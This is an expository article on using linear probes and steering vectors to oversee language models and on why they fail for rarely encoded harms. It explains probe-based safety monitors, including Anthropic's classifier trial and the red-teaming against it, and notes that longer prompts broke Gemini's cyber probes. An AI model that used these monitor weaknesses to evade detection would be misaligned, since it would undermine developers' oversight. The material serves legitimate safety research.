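# Limits of controlling AI models through concepts they already represent

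## Probes, steering vectors and the concepts they depend on

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next. Developers mostly oversee such a model by reading its output or having another model read it. Other methods work on the numbers the model computes as it processes text. A linear probe uses those numbers to estimate how likely it is that a conversation concerns, say, making a nerve agent. A steering vector changes the numbers so that the model shows more or less of some behaviour, such as flattery. Both tools take little compute, and companies already run probes on live traffic. But both work only if the model already encodes the relevant concept in a form the tool can use. Models probably encode a familiar harm such as phishing this way, but may not encode a rare or new one.

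### Activations and layers

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, write one layer's step like this:

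$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the list after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the list after the attention term is added. The attention term brings in information from other tokens. The MLP term is a small network that works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token.

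An activation is the list of numbers $h_\ell$ at one layer and one token. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, according to *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical errors in language models. That makes about 131,000 numbers per token.

Hardly any of these numbers means anything by itself. A single number often responds to several unrelated concepts, and the arithmetic of the running list doesn't favour any coordinate over another. So for each concept, researchers look for a direction, which is a weighted combination of all the coordinates that rises and falls with the concept.

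### Training a linear probe

Suppose a developer wants to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The raw material is a set of prompts with labels: $y = 1$ for an attack, $y = 0$ for anything else, ideally including plenty of innocent security questions. The developer runs each prompt through the model, picks a layer somewhere in the middle and stores the activation $h$ there, often as an average over the prompt's tokens. Next comes the fitting of one weight per coordinate, $w$, and a constant $b$, so that the score

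$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

comes out near 1 for attacks and near 0 for the rest. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The fitting minimises the cross-entropy,

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big],$$

a penalty that grows steeply when the probe puts high confidence on the wrong label. The model itself never changes. In use, the developer sets a threshold, and a prompt that scores above it triggers a refusal or a closer look. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, start from this recipe for Google's models, and they choose the threshold on separate data with false alarms weighted most heavily.

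The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. For an idealised case the number follows from a short calculation. Let the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width, with centres $d'$ standard deviations apart. The difference between a random positive score and a random negative one then follows a bell curve too, centred on $d'$ and wider by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. The chance that this difference is above zero is

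$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $d' = 3$ the AUROC is about 0.98. With $d' = 0.2$ it is about 0.56, barely better than a coin.

The 0.98 figure somewhat overstates how useful the probe would be in practice, because a service with millions of users needs a very low rate of false alarms. At a threshold that only 0.1% of harmless prompts exceed, the probe with $d' = 3$ catches about 46% of the harmful prompts, and the probe with $d' = 0.2$ catches about 0.2%. Catching 99% at the same threshold would take a $d'$ of about 5.4. A concept can therefore be clearly detectable in the activations and still be too weak a signal for a probe to serve as the only detector.

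### Building and adding a steering vector

Steering starts from the same kind of material. The developer collects activations from examples that show a behaviour and from examples that do not, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \bar{h}_{+} - \bar{h}_{-}$$

This difference of means is the steering vector $v$. While the model generates text, the developer adds a multiple of it to the activation at the chosen layer, $h \to h + \lambda v$, and the later layers compute from the altered activation. A positive $\lambda$ pushes the model towards the behaviour, and a negative one pushes it away.

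*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes an early version that used the difference in activations between two prompts, such as one about love and one about hate. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged the difference over many pairs of prompts to reduce noise. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, but one ended with the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour and the other with the letter of the other answer. They read the activations at that letter and added the mean difference at every token after the user's prompt.

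Panickssery and colleagues' main demonstration was of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. When a user proposes to eat nothing but dessert, the model with the vector added at twice its strength calls this a great idea, while the model with the vector subtracted explains that it cannot recommend such a diet. The scores on multiple-choice tests were more mixed. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the average probability of answers that accept correction by the developers rose from 0.57 to 0.83 with the relevant vector added, and fell to 0.45 with it subtracted. Sycophancy in the same model hardly changed, with scores of 0.63 without steering, 0.60 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted. Larger multipliers made the generated text worse.

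### The linear representation hypothesis

The standard explanation for why such crude arithmetic works is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models store concepts as directions in activation space. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits the hypothesis into two claims that people often treat as one.

Linear representation is a claim about how the activation is built. Let $z_i$ be the strength of concept $i$ in a text. Each concept has a vector $a_i$, and the activation is the sum

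$$h = \sum_i z_i\, a_i .$$

Linear accessibility is a claim about reading the concept back out. For concept $i$ there is a probe vector $b_i$ whose weighted sum comes within a small error of the true strength:

$$|\, b_i \cdot h - z_i \,| < \varepsilon .$$

A concept's probe vector and its steering vector need not be the same. Suppose activations have only two numbers, "cat" has the vector (1, 0) and "happy" has the vector (1, 1). A text about a happy cat gives their sum, (2, 1). The probe vector (1, −1) measures "cat" exactly, because its dot product is 1 with the cat vector and 0 with the happy vector. The probe vector (0, 1) does the same for "happy". If a developer tries to increase "cat" by adding its probe vector, (1, −1), to a neutral activation at (0, 0), the cat reading rises by 2 and the happy reading falls by 1. Adding the cat vector, (1, 0), instead would raise "cat" by 1 and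 leave "happy" unchanged.

Detection therefore needs linear accessibility, which means that some weighted sum of the activation's entries recovers the harm concept, however the model built the activation. Steering relies on linear representation, since adding a vector changes one concept cleanly only if the activation is a sum in which that concept has its own term. Garg and colleagues prove that linear accessibility requires more dimensions than linear representation alone.

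By the same sum, a difference of means contains every $a_i$ multiplied by the gap in concept $i$ between the two sets of examples. If the sets differ only in sycophancy, only the sycophancy vector remains. If the sycophantic examples are also more cheerful, the result also includes some of the cheerfulness vector. The pairs differ in a single letter to avoid this.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 papers from 2025 that use the term, against 11 from 2023, and they criticize most of them for assuming the hypothesis without testing it. Counterexamples show that the strong version, which claims that every concept has a direction, is false. No experiment could refute the weak version, which claims only that some concepts have one. Lee and colleagues propose testing the claim for one concept at a time, in a stated model, at a stated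 layer and on stated data. This approach makes sense for oversight, because knowing that sentiment and truthfulness have directions does not help if the open question is about a pathogen.

### When the encoding fails

*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 130 papers on steering and related methods and identifies the assumptions those methods make. The basic assumption is that the model represents the concept. Most methods also assume that the representation is a linear direction, stays the same in every context and throughout a text, and sits in a single layer. Representations are often more complicated than this. Wehner and colleagues cite one study that found 800 mutually orthogonal vectors that each pushed a model towards writing code.

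The assumptions can break in ways that call for different remedies.

A concept is weakly encoded if its linear trace is small or mixed with the traces of other concepts. The probe with $d' = 0.2$ is for such a concept. It does better than chance, but not by enough to be useful, and a steering vector for the same concept will include a good deal that is unrelated to it.

When a concept is encoded nonlinearly, the activations contain the information but no single direction recovers it. For example, a request might be dangerous exactly when it has one of two properties but not both. The average activations for dangerous and safe requests can then coincide even though the two classes are distinct, so the difference of means is close to zero. A more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, may still find the concept.

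The last possibility is that the model doesn't represent the concept at all. Its activations then carry no usable information about whether the harm is present, so every possible probe has an AUROC of 0.5. Steering fails too because, as Wehner and colleagues explain, these methods draw on the model's own representations and can't control a concept the network never learned to represent.

The method for computing a steering vector always returns a vector, even when the model doesn't represent the concept, so a missing concept is easy to overlook. With 100 unrelated examples on each side, chance alone produces a difference of means about one seventh as long as the typical distance between an activation and the overall average. The developer can tell that such a vector is noise only by testing it.

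### Reading a probe's result

A failed probe doesn't prove that a model lacks the information. The best-known example is a small model that Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023, which was trained only on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, as Lee and colleagues recount, but probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The model's activations encoded the board relative to the player about to move. Because that player changes every turn, no fixed direction could represent "black".

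The same lesson applies to harm categories, which people write for legal and practical reasons, not to match the concepts a model represents. A probe can also fail because it reads the wrong layer or token, or because it had too few labels. Barez and colleagues list "not encoded" among the conclusions that nobody should draw from low probe accuracy. It is therefore hard to establish from probes alone that a model lacks a concept. After many failures with different layers, labels and types of probe, a developer can conclude at most that the model probably doesn't represent the concept in any accessible form.

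A probe's success can be misleading. A probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labelling of 4,000 examples, including a random one, so only its accuracy on new examples counts. Even a probe that is accurate on new examples may be detecting something that merely accompanies the harm, such as technical vocabulary. A flexible probe may also compute the answer itself from information scattered across the activations. Barez and colleagues separate these cases by asking whether a property is encoded in the activations or only computable from them. They recommend using the simplest probe that works and comparing it with one trained on random labels.

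Even if a probe passes all of these tests, it does not show that the model uses the information, because activations can hold information from earlier steps that no later layer reads. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from image models that count objects. At the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the activations that belong to the objects, but swapping those parts between images no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, swapping them did change the answer, though probes recovered little about the count there.

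This matters a great deal for steering but hardly at all for detection, because a filter only needs the information to be present. In the medical study, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, the weights of trained probes and the difference vectors pointed in clearly different directions, but they sorted errors into three kinds about equally well, at 51.2% and 51.5%, compared with roughly 34% for a random control. Detection results therefore did not show which direction to steer along, and steering along a fixed direction did not correct the errors.

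### Probes in use

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest public account of probes in a working safeguard. It describes a system that guards the company's Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system's training data follow the method of *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). People write a "constitution" defining harmful and permissible content, and language models generate many examples from it.

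The probe has the form given above, except that its input joins the activations from every layer into one list. Using fewer layers gave worse results, which suggests that the usual single-layer probe misses useful information. Timing was a harder problem, because the labels describe a whole exchange between user and model, but the probe must score each token while the model is still writing. If two exchanges share a harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe's score on that opening to 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues average the score over 16 tokens and concentrate the training penalty on the tokens where the score is highest, so the probe can score the opening as harmless and raise its score later.

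Running a probe takes almost no extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. By one estimate, an all-layer probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier model.

The probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a fine-tuned language model, and a weighted combination of the two scores determines the final decision. In a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The probe can use a low threshold despite the false alarms this causes, because its mistakes lead to some extra computation rather than a refusal. Hired attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the system and found one serious weakness, but none of them found a method that worked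 on all eight test questions.

This is strong evidence that probes can defend against disguised requests for known harms. The attackers varied their wording, format and tricks, but their target questions came from the weapons domain that the constitution covers. Google also runs probes in Gemini to guard against cyberattacks, and Kramár and colleagues found that simply making the prompts longer was enough to break probes trained on short ones.

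## How exposure in training turns a concept into a direction

Language models form directions for some concepts during training but not for others, and a leading explanation is exposure. The more often a concept helps a model predict its training text, the more likely the model seems to encode it as a direction. If this holds for harms, probes and steering vectors should work worse for rare harms. However, most of the evidence comes from simple facts, such as the capitals of countries.

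### Why next-token prediction favours directions

In training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and gradient descent adjusts its weights a little each time to make the correct token more probable. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* that this is enough to produce linear structure in a simplified setting. They treat language as a set of yes-or-no concepts, some of which a text settles while leaving others open. For example, after "The ruler of a kingdom is a", the next word must refer to royalty, but it could be "king" or "queen". Those two words differ only in gender, and so do "man" and "woman".

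At its last layer, a language model compares the activation $f(x)$ for a text $x$ with a stored vector $g(y)$ for each token $y$, and turns the results into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}$$

Dividing the probabilities of two tokens cancels the denominator, and the logarithm of the ratio is

$$\ln\frac{p(\text{king}\mid x)}{p(\text{queen}\mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(\text{king})-g(\text{queen})\big).$$

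If gender is independent of every other concept, then in a text that leaves gender open, the ratio of "king" to "queen" equals the ratio of "man" to "woman", so $f(x)$ has the same dot product with both differences. If this holds for every such text, the two differences must be identical, except for any component whose dot product with all of these activations is zero. The difference they share is a gender direction.

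Real concepts are rarely independent, so Jiang and colleagues also prove a result without that assumption. It concerns texts that do settle the concept. After "She ruled the country as its", the word "king" should have a probability of zero. The formula never gives zero, so gradient descent keeps pushing the vectors further apart. Let $f_1$ be the activation for a text that makes the concept true, $f_0$ the activation for one that makes it false, and $\Delta_c$ the difference between the vectors of two tokens that differ only in this concept. The relevant part of the training penalty is

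$$\sum_c \big( e^{-\Delta_c\cdot f_1} + e^{\Delta_c\cdot f_0}\big).$$

For every pair of words $c$, the dot product with $f_1$ must become large and positive, and the dot product with $f_0$ large and negative. Gradient descent on this kind of penalty converges to one best direction, so the differences for all pairs end up parallel.

Simulations with three to seven concepts support this. The differences belonging to one concept had average cosine similarities of at least 0.97, where 1 means parallel. In Llama 2, the difference between French and Spanish versions of a sentence was more similar to the matching difference between words than to unrelated differences, but the similarities were well below those in the simulations.

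Neither proof gives the amount of text that a concept needs. The second describes the limit of endless training, and a rare concept gets few updates. The variety of the text also matters. Jiang and colleagues give an example with three concepts in which the training contexts settle only the first two. The second concept got a direction, but that direction changed with the value of the first concept. A wider range of contexts separated the two concepts. By analogy, if a model's training text mentions a toxin only in medical writing, the model might have one direction for it there and no reliable direction for it in a recipe. This is speculative, since linear structure also persisted with some incomplete sets of contexts in the simulations.

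A bigger gap between the theory and the tools is that the proofs cover only the last layer, as Lee and colleagues point out, whereas developers usually probe and steer in the middle layers. In experiments, linear structure is clearest in those middle layers, and nobody has fully explained why.

### Counting how often is often enough

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) measured exposure in training using 25 factual relations, such as a country and its capital or a musician and their instrument. They excluded one relation from the analysis because 74% of its answers were "Antarctica". For each relation, they tested whether a single simple formula could approximate much of the model's computation.

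Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let $s$ be the activation at the subject, "Miles Davis", in a middle layer, and let $o$ be the final activation from which the model produces the object, "trumpet". The formula is

$$o \approx W s + b,$$

with the same matrix $W$ and vector $b$ for every musician. To find $W$, Merullo and colleagues used eight examples per relation. For each example they calculated how much every number in $o$ changes when a number in $s$ changes slightly, and then averaged the resulting tables. The vector $b$ is the average of what remains after subtracting $Ws$ from $o$.

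A good approximation could still be a coincidence, so they also measured a causality score. To make the model answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet", they ran the formula backwards and found the change in $s$ that should produce the new answer:

$$\Delta s = W^{+}\,(o_{\text{guitar}} - o_{\text{trumpet}}),$$

where $W^{+}$ is an approximate inverse of $W$. They added this change to the subject's activation and let the later layers run as usual. The causality score is the share of such edits that change the prediction to the intended object. This makes it a close relative of a steering test.

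Merullo and colleagues still had to count how often each subject and its object appeared together in the training data. Few developers publish that data, so the team used two OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and searched the roughly 2 trillion tokens of the models' training text for more than 10,000 names and terms. They also used GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters.

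Causality scores correlated more strongly with the average number of times a relation's subjects and objects appeared together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the objects alone (0.59). The average causality score exceeded 0.9 once the subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B.

These thresholds are low for text collections of this size. Over OLMo-7B's whole training run, 1,000 joint appearances is one per 2 billion tokens. The stage of training also made little difference. Merullo and colleagues examined eight saved versions of the OLMo models, from 41 billion tokens of training onwards, and relations that had passed the threshold by the earliest version already had high scores. The thresholds suggest that larger models need fewer examples, but three models are too few to establish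 this, and GPT-J had different training data.

The linearity of a relation can also be used to estimate roughly how often its objects appeared in training. A statistical model fitted on OLMo-7B predicted the frequency of objects in GPT-J's training data to within a factor of ten in 65% of cases, compared with 31% for guessing the average frequency. An auditor could in principle use this method to learn what a company's model had seen without access to the company's data. However, the advantage shrank to 49% against 41% when a model fitted on GPT-J was used to predict frequencies in OLMo's data. Some estimates were also badly wrong for rare items, which an auditor of dangerous knowledge would care about most. For example, the constellation Boötes was estimated to appear about 975,000 times, but it actually appeared 2,817 times.

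### Knowing the answer without a clean linear form

A star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in OLMo-7B's training data. The model still learned these facts, naming the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included five solved examples. But the formula that works for capitals and currencies changed the model's answer in only 44% of attempts (the causality score).

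Among 24 relations, only the star relation and the relation between products and companies had accuracy far above causality, and both are rare. Merullo and colleagues do not know how the model answers the star questions. Across all the relations in the finished model, accuracy and causality differed by 11 percentage points on average. At some points in training, causality was higher than accuracy. For foods and their countries of origin, causality reached 65% while accuracy was still at 42%.

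If the star result extended to harms, it would be a problem for oversight. A model might learn enough about an obscure dangerous technique to explain it without encoding it in a form that a steering vector can act on. A developer who assumed that ability and linear structure always occur together would miss this.

The result is weaker evidence about detection, which needs only the information to be present. A probe for "this star is in Orion" might work well in OLMo-7B despite the 44% figure. The five solved examples in the prompt also give the model more help than it would have in ordinary use.

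### How truth becomes a direction

A fact about Miles Davis is much narrower than a harm category. Truth is a better comparison because in many models one direction separates true statements from false ones across subjects as different as arithmetic and geography. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model trained only to predict text encodes truth because false statements tend to appear together. After a claim that the moon landing was a hoax, a page is more likely to include a claim that the Earth is flat, so a model that registers the first claim as false can better predict the second.

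Their evidence from real text is modest. In 2,913 annotated news articles, two event descriptions from the same article were both labeled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But that label covers events that an article reports as not having happened, rather than false claims.

They then built a small artificial world to test the idea. Each training example contains two facts in a row: a subject with its attribute, then another subject with its attribute. With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that works out from the first fact whether the example is true can predict the second attribute better. When there are many possible attributes, the improvement in bits per example is

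$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho).$$

The entropy of an example's true/false label is 1 bit when half the training examples are true, 0.08 bits when 99% are, 0.01 bits at 99.9% and zero at 100%. As false examples become rarer, training pushes a model less strongly to encode truth.

In the main experiment, the model had a single layer and 99% of the examples were true. It memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches of training. It then gave the memorised attribute even in false examples, and a linear probe could not separate true examples from false ones. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, when the model had trained on around a million examples, about 10,000 of them false. The direction appeared later when false examples were rarer, but it still appeared when only one example in a thousand was false.

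When every example was true, no truth direction formed. The model learned to ignore the first fact because it did not help predict the second, and so lost the information needed to compare the two. But when Ravfogel and colleagues held attention fixed in a simpler version of the model, so that it could not ignore the first fact, a truth direction formed even without false examples.

The artificial world also shows how a linear encoding can arise from a nonlinear one. Once the model has memorised the facts, the contributions of a subject and its correct attribute to the activation largely cancel. A wrong attribute leaves a remainder, so false examples have longer activations. No weighted sum of the activation's entries equals this length, so a linear probe cannot measure it. The model then normalises the activation, dividing it by its length. This makes a component that was the same in all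 examples smaller in the false ones, and a linear probe can detect that difference.

Real models differ in some ways. In Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published training snapshots, the AUROC of a truth probe rose gradually, from 0.59 after 3,000 steps to 0.75 after 20,000 and 0.84 after 110,000. It was rising while the model was still learning facts, and normalisation did not seem to be responsible. The incentive does seem to exist in real models. Llama 3 8B gave the right answer 4.55 times less probability when a question followed two false sentences than when it followed two true ones. Steering with a difference-of-means vector for truth tended to raise that probability again.

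This work suggests that frequent mentions of a harmful topic in training text are not enough for a model to learn a distinction within that topic. The text must also contain cases on both sides of the distinction, and the distinction must help the model predict what comes next. Whether a chemistry question comes from a student or a poisoner may hardly affect the next sentence of a textbook, so a model could learn the chemistry thoroughly while training puts little pressure on it to encode the difference.

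### What harmful training data leaves behind

Merullo and colleagues used existing training data, whereas Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) controlled the exposure themselves in *DANGERLENS*, a study of harms. They made two versions of each of three small Qwen1.5 models, with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. They gave one version only safety training, and trained the other on 1,000 examples of harmful answers before giving it the same safety training. Afterwards, both versions complied with fewer than 0.5% of the harmful requests in a standard test.

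To examine the activations behind the refusals, Yang and colleagues translated each one into the 20 words it made most likely as output. A separate language model, which was not told which version it was judging, counted the words that named a harmful goal or a means to it. During one refusal, for example, the list included "phishing". The test covered 800 prompts in eight categories of harm.

The versions with earlier harmful training had slightly more such words per list, by about 0.07 in the smallest model, 0.11 in the middle one and 0.07 in the largest. The difference was reversed for cyber abuse and identity-based abuse in the largest model, and for physical harm in the smallest. With a simpler, standard translation method, the overall difference vanished in the smallest model and shrank to about 0.05 and 0.04 in the others.

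A behavioural test gave a clearer result. Yang and colleagues trained both versions on 200 additional harmful examples. The middle-sized model then complied with 45% of harmful requests with the earlier exposure and 33% without it. After 800 examples, this difference had disappeared.

Yang and colleagues chose which models got the harmful examples, so their experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation would be. But the exposed versions also had 1,000 more training examples than the others, and extra training on any material might explain some of the difference. A list of favoured words is also not a concept direction, so the experiment doesn't show that exposure would make a linear probe more accurate. It does show that earlier exposure can leave a faint trace that safety training does not remove, which gives developers a reason not to infer from a refusal that the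 model lacks the concept.

In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering vectors for refusal work better when they are built from examples in the model's own training data. They built difference-of-means vectors from sets of refused and answered requests. They scored each vector by how often it turned refusals into answers and answers into refusals, averaged over both directions. Their main model was Tülu-3-8B, whose fine-tuning data is public, and three of their seven datasets came from that data.

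Bodin and colleagues conclude that vectors work better when they are made from data the model was trained on. The averages are consistent with this: 0.96 for Tülu's three training datasets and 0.89 for the other four. But the same three datasets also did better on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has no known training on any of the seven, and the gap was larger there (0.91 against 0.82). The two models share a base model, though, which might help vectors transfer between them.

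CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should refuse, gives a more telling comparison because only part of it was in Tülu's training data. The two parts scored almost the same on Tülu, at 0.924 and 0.928. One dataset from outside the training data also scored higher than two of the three from inside it. The choice of examples clearly matters, since scores on Tülu ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, but there is little sign that training on those particular examples is the reason. So developers can probably build a good vector for a familiar behaviour from examples the model has never seen.

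### From facts to harms

The evidence does not support a threshold of about 1,000 mentions, or any other number, that a harm must reach before a probe or a steering vector will work.

The strongest result is a correlation, because Merullo and colleagues could not afford to retrain the models with different amounts of text about each relation. Relations that come up often may differ from rare ones in other ways that favour a linear form, such as being simpler or appearing in more varied contexts. Lee and colleagues list as an open problem whether joint appearance causes linear structure and whether it is the only factor. The models are also small by current standards, with at most 7 billion parameters.

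A harm category also differs in kind from a pair of names. Merullo and colleagues found a hint that this difference matters. When they tested eight commonsense relations, such as the one between a task and the person who does it, the correlation with causality dropped to 0.42. One likely reason is that counting word pairs measures exposure poorly for such relations. A text can explain at length what historians do without using the phrases "researching history" and "historian" together.

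It is hard to see what one would count in the training data for "requests for help with a cyberattack". The category covers many techniques, described in many vocabularies, and whether a request belongs in it often depends on the request's purpose. The same command for scanning a network appears in a course for administrators and in a break-in. A developer can search the training data for the name of a toxin, but no similar search term finds the passages that would teach a model to separate dangerous questions about the toxin from harmless ones.

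Harm categories may also be easier to learn than facts in one respect. A star's name doesn't reveal its constellation, so the model has to learn each pair separately. But a harmful request usually has familiar parts, such as an intention to injure, a need for secrecy or a demand for instructions. If the model already encodes those parts as directions, a probe might detect a harm that the training data hardly mentioned. Thresholds for isolated facts would then overestimate how much exposure a harm category needs.

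It seems reasonable to carry over the ordering. Other things being equal, a harm discussed often and in many settings in the training text should have a cleaner encoding than one barely mentioned. Yang and colleagues' experiment weakly supports this, and an experiment in which Li and colleagues added toxic text to a model's training data points the same way.

The ordering also means that one safety measure may weaken another. Some developers filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. If a model needs exposure to form a usable direction, filtering will also weaken the probes and steering vectors meant to catch whatever gets through. This matters little if the model learns nothing useful about the harm, but it is worse if the model still picks up the knowledge from a few scattered mentions, as OLMo-7B did with constellations.

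## Weakly encoded concepts and interference from other concepts

A concept that rarely came up in training may leave only a faint linear trace in a model's activations. One likely reason is that a model has many more concepts to store than there are numbers in an activation, so their directions overlap. A probe for one concept then also responds to others, and a steering vector for one concept changes others. Probes and steering can still work fairly well for common concepts, but in small experiments the concepts with the least training data overlap the most.

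### More concepts than dimensions

A space with $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ directions at right angles to each other. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, and people write about far more than 4,096 things. Storing more concepts than there are dimensions is called superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also requires that some method can still recover each concept from the activation to within a set error.

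The usual measure of overlap is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 0 at right angles and 1 when they coincide. The Welch bound, a result from signal processing, gives the least overlap that crowding forces. Among any $m$ directions in $d$ dimensions, with $m$ larger than $d$, at least one pair has a cosine of size

$$\sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d\,(m-1)}}$$

or more. For 12 directions in 4 dimensions this is 0.43. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions it is only 0.016, an angle of about 89 degrees.

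So crowding alone forces very little overlap between any two concepts in a large model. Serious interference requires either many small overlaps that add up, or directions that lie much closer together than they have to. Training can bring directions this close. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes small networks that arrange concepts by how often they occur together, because overlap between concepts that appear in the same text can help the network reconstruct both. If a harm appears in training text mostly alongside some harmless subject, its direction may end up close to that subject's direction, though nobody seems to have tested this.

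### What overlap does to a probe

Take an activation that is a sum of concept vectors $a_j$, each multiplied by its concept's strength $z_j$, plus some leftover variation $\xi$. A probe for concept $i$ with weights $b_i$ then gives the reading

$$b_i\cdot h = z_i\,(b_i\cdot a_i) + \sum_{j\neq i} z_j\,(b_i\cdot a_j) + b_i\cdot \xi .$$

The first term is the signal, and the sum is interference. Every other concept in the text changes the reading in proportion to the inner product of the probe with that concept's vector, raising it if the product is positive and lowering it if the product is negative.

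Suppose activations have two numbers, "toxin" has the vector (1, 0) and "pesticide" has the vector (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, and their cosine is 0.6. A developer uses the toxin vector as the probe and sets the alarm threshold at 0.5. A text that mentions a toxin at strength 1 gets a reading of 1. A farming manual that mentions pesticides at strength 2 and no toxin has the activation (1.2, 1.6) and gets a reading of 1.2, so it triggers a false alarm with a higher reading than the text that mentions a toxin.

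The developer can fix this with a different probe, (1, −0.75). Its product with the toxin vector is 1 and its product with the pesticide vector is 0, so the manual now scores 0. But suppose the model also stores "vaccine" at (0, 1). The new probe's product with that vector is −0.75, so a text containing both a toxin and a vaccine at strength 1 scores only 0.25, and the alarm doesn't go off. The original probe's product with the vaccine vector was 0. In two dimensions, no probe for toxins can have a product of 0 with both the pesticide and vaccine vectors, because only the zero vector is at right angles to both.

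Ignoring a neighbour makes a probe noisier even when there is no third concept. The corrected probe is 1.25 times as long as the original, so it amplifies random variation in the activation by the same factor. In general, a probe that reads one concept at full strength and ignores a neighbour with cosine $c$ has length at least $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$. Suppose a probe that doesn't have to ignore a neighbour separates the two classes by $d' = 3$, for an AUROC of 0.98. Ignoring a neighbour with a cosine of 0.6 lowers $d'$ to 2.4 and the AUROC to 0.96. With a cosine of 0.95, $d'$ is 0.94 and the AUROC is 0.75.

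A concept whose vector is short has the same problem. At a third of the original length, $d'$ drops from 3 to 1 and the AUROC to 0.76. A developer can't tell from a probe's score alone whether a vector is short or has a close neighbour. The difference matters because training on more varied harmless examples can make a probe ignore a neighbour, with some added noise, but can't lengthen a short vector.

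### What overlap does to a steering vector

When a developer adds $\lambda$ times the direction $a_i$ to an activation, the component along another direction $a_j$ becomes

$$a_j\cdot(h+\lambda a_i) = a_j\cdot h + \lambda\, a_j\cdot a_i .$$

For directions of length 1, the last product is the cosine of the angle between them, so the shift is $\lambda$ times that cosine. In the example, subtracting two units of "toxin" lowers the component along "pesticide" by 1.2. The side effects grow with $\lambda$, so they are larger for a concept that changes the model's behaviour only when $\lambda$ is large.

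This calculation only roughly predicts what the model will do, because later layers may read a concept along a direction other than its own. If they read "pesticide" with the vector (0, 1.25), subtracting "toxin" doesn't change that reading.

Measurements confirm that the cosine predicts poorly. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) built difference-of-means vectors for 67 behaviours in three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. In each model, about 50 of the vectors reliably changed their target behaviours. The researchers steered with each of these vectors at five strengths, and a separate model scored every output from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviours.

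Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or 22 to 33 side effects for each behaviour steered. A typical side effect moved the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points across the usable range of steering strengths, whereas random vectors moved scores by about 0.007. The cosine between two steering vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several other similarity measures explained 23%. Developers often use a vector's cosine with the refusal direction as a safety check, but it had no positive correlation with the vector's effect on refusal.

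No similarity measure could have predicted these side effects well, because similarity is the same in both directions, while side effects can differ. In the smallest model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours where steering towards each one significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of cases. Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better by using unsteered text to estimate how a vector changes as it passes through the later layers, then applying probes to the result. In the cases that their method flagged, it correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease 68–78% of the time.

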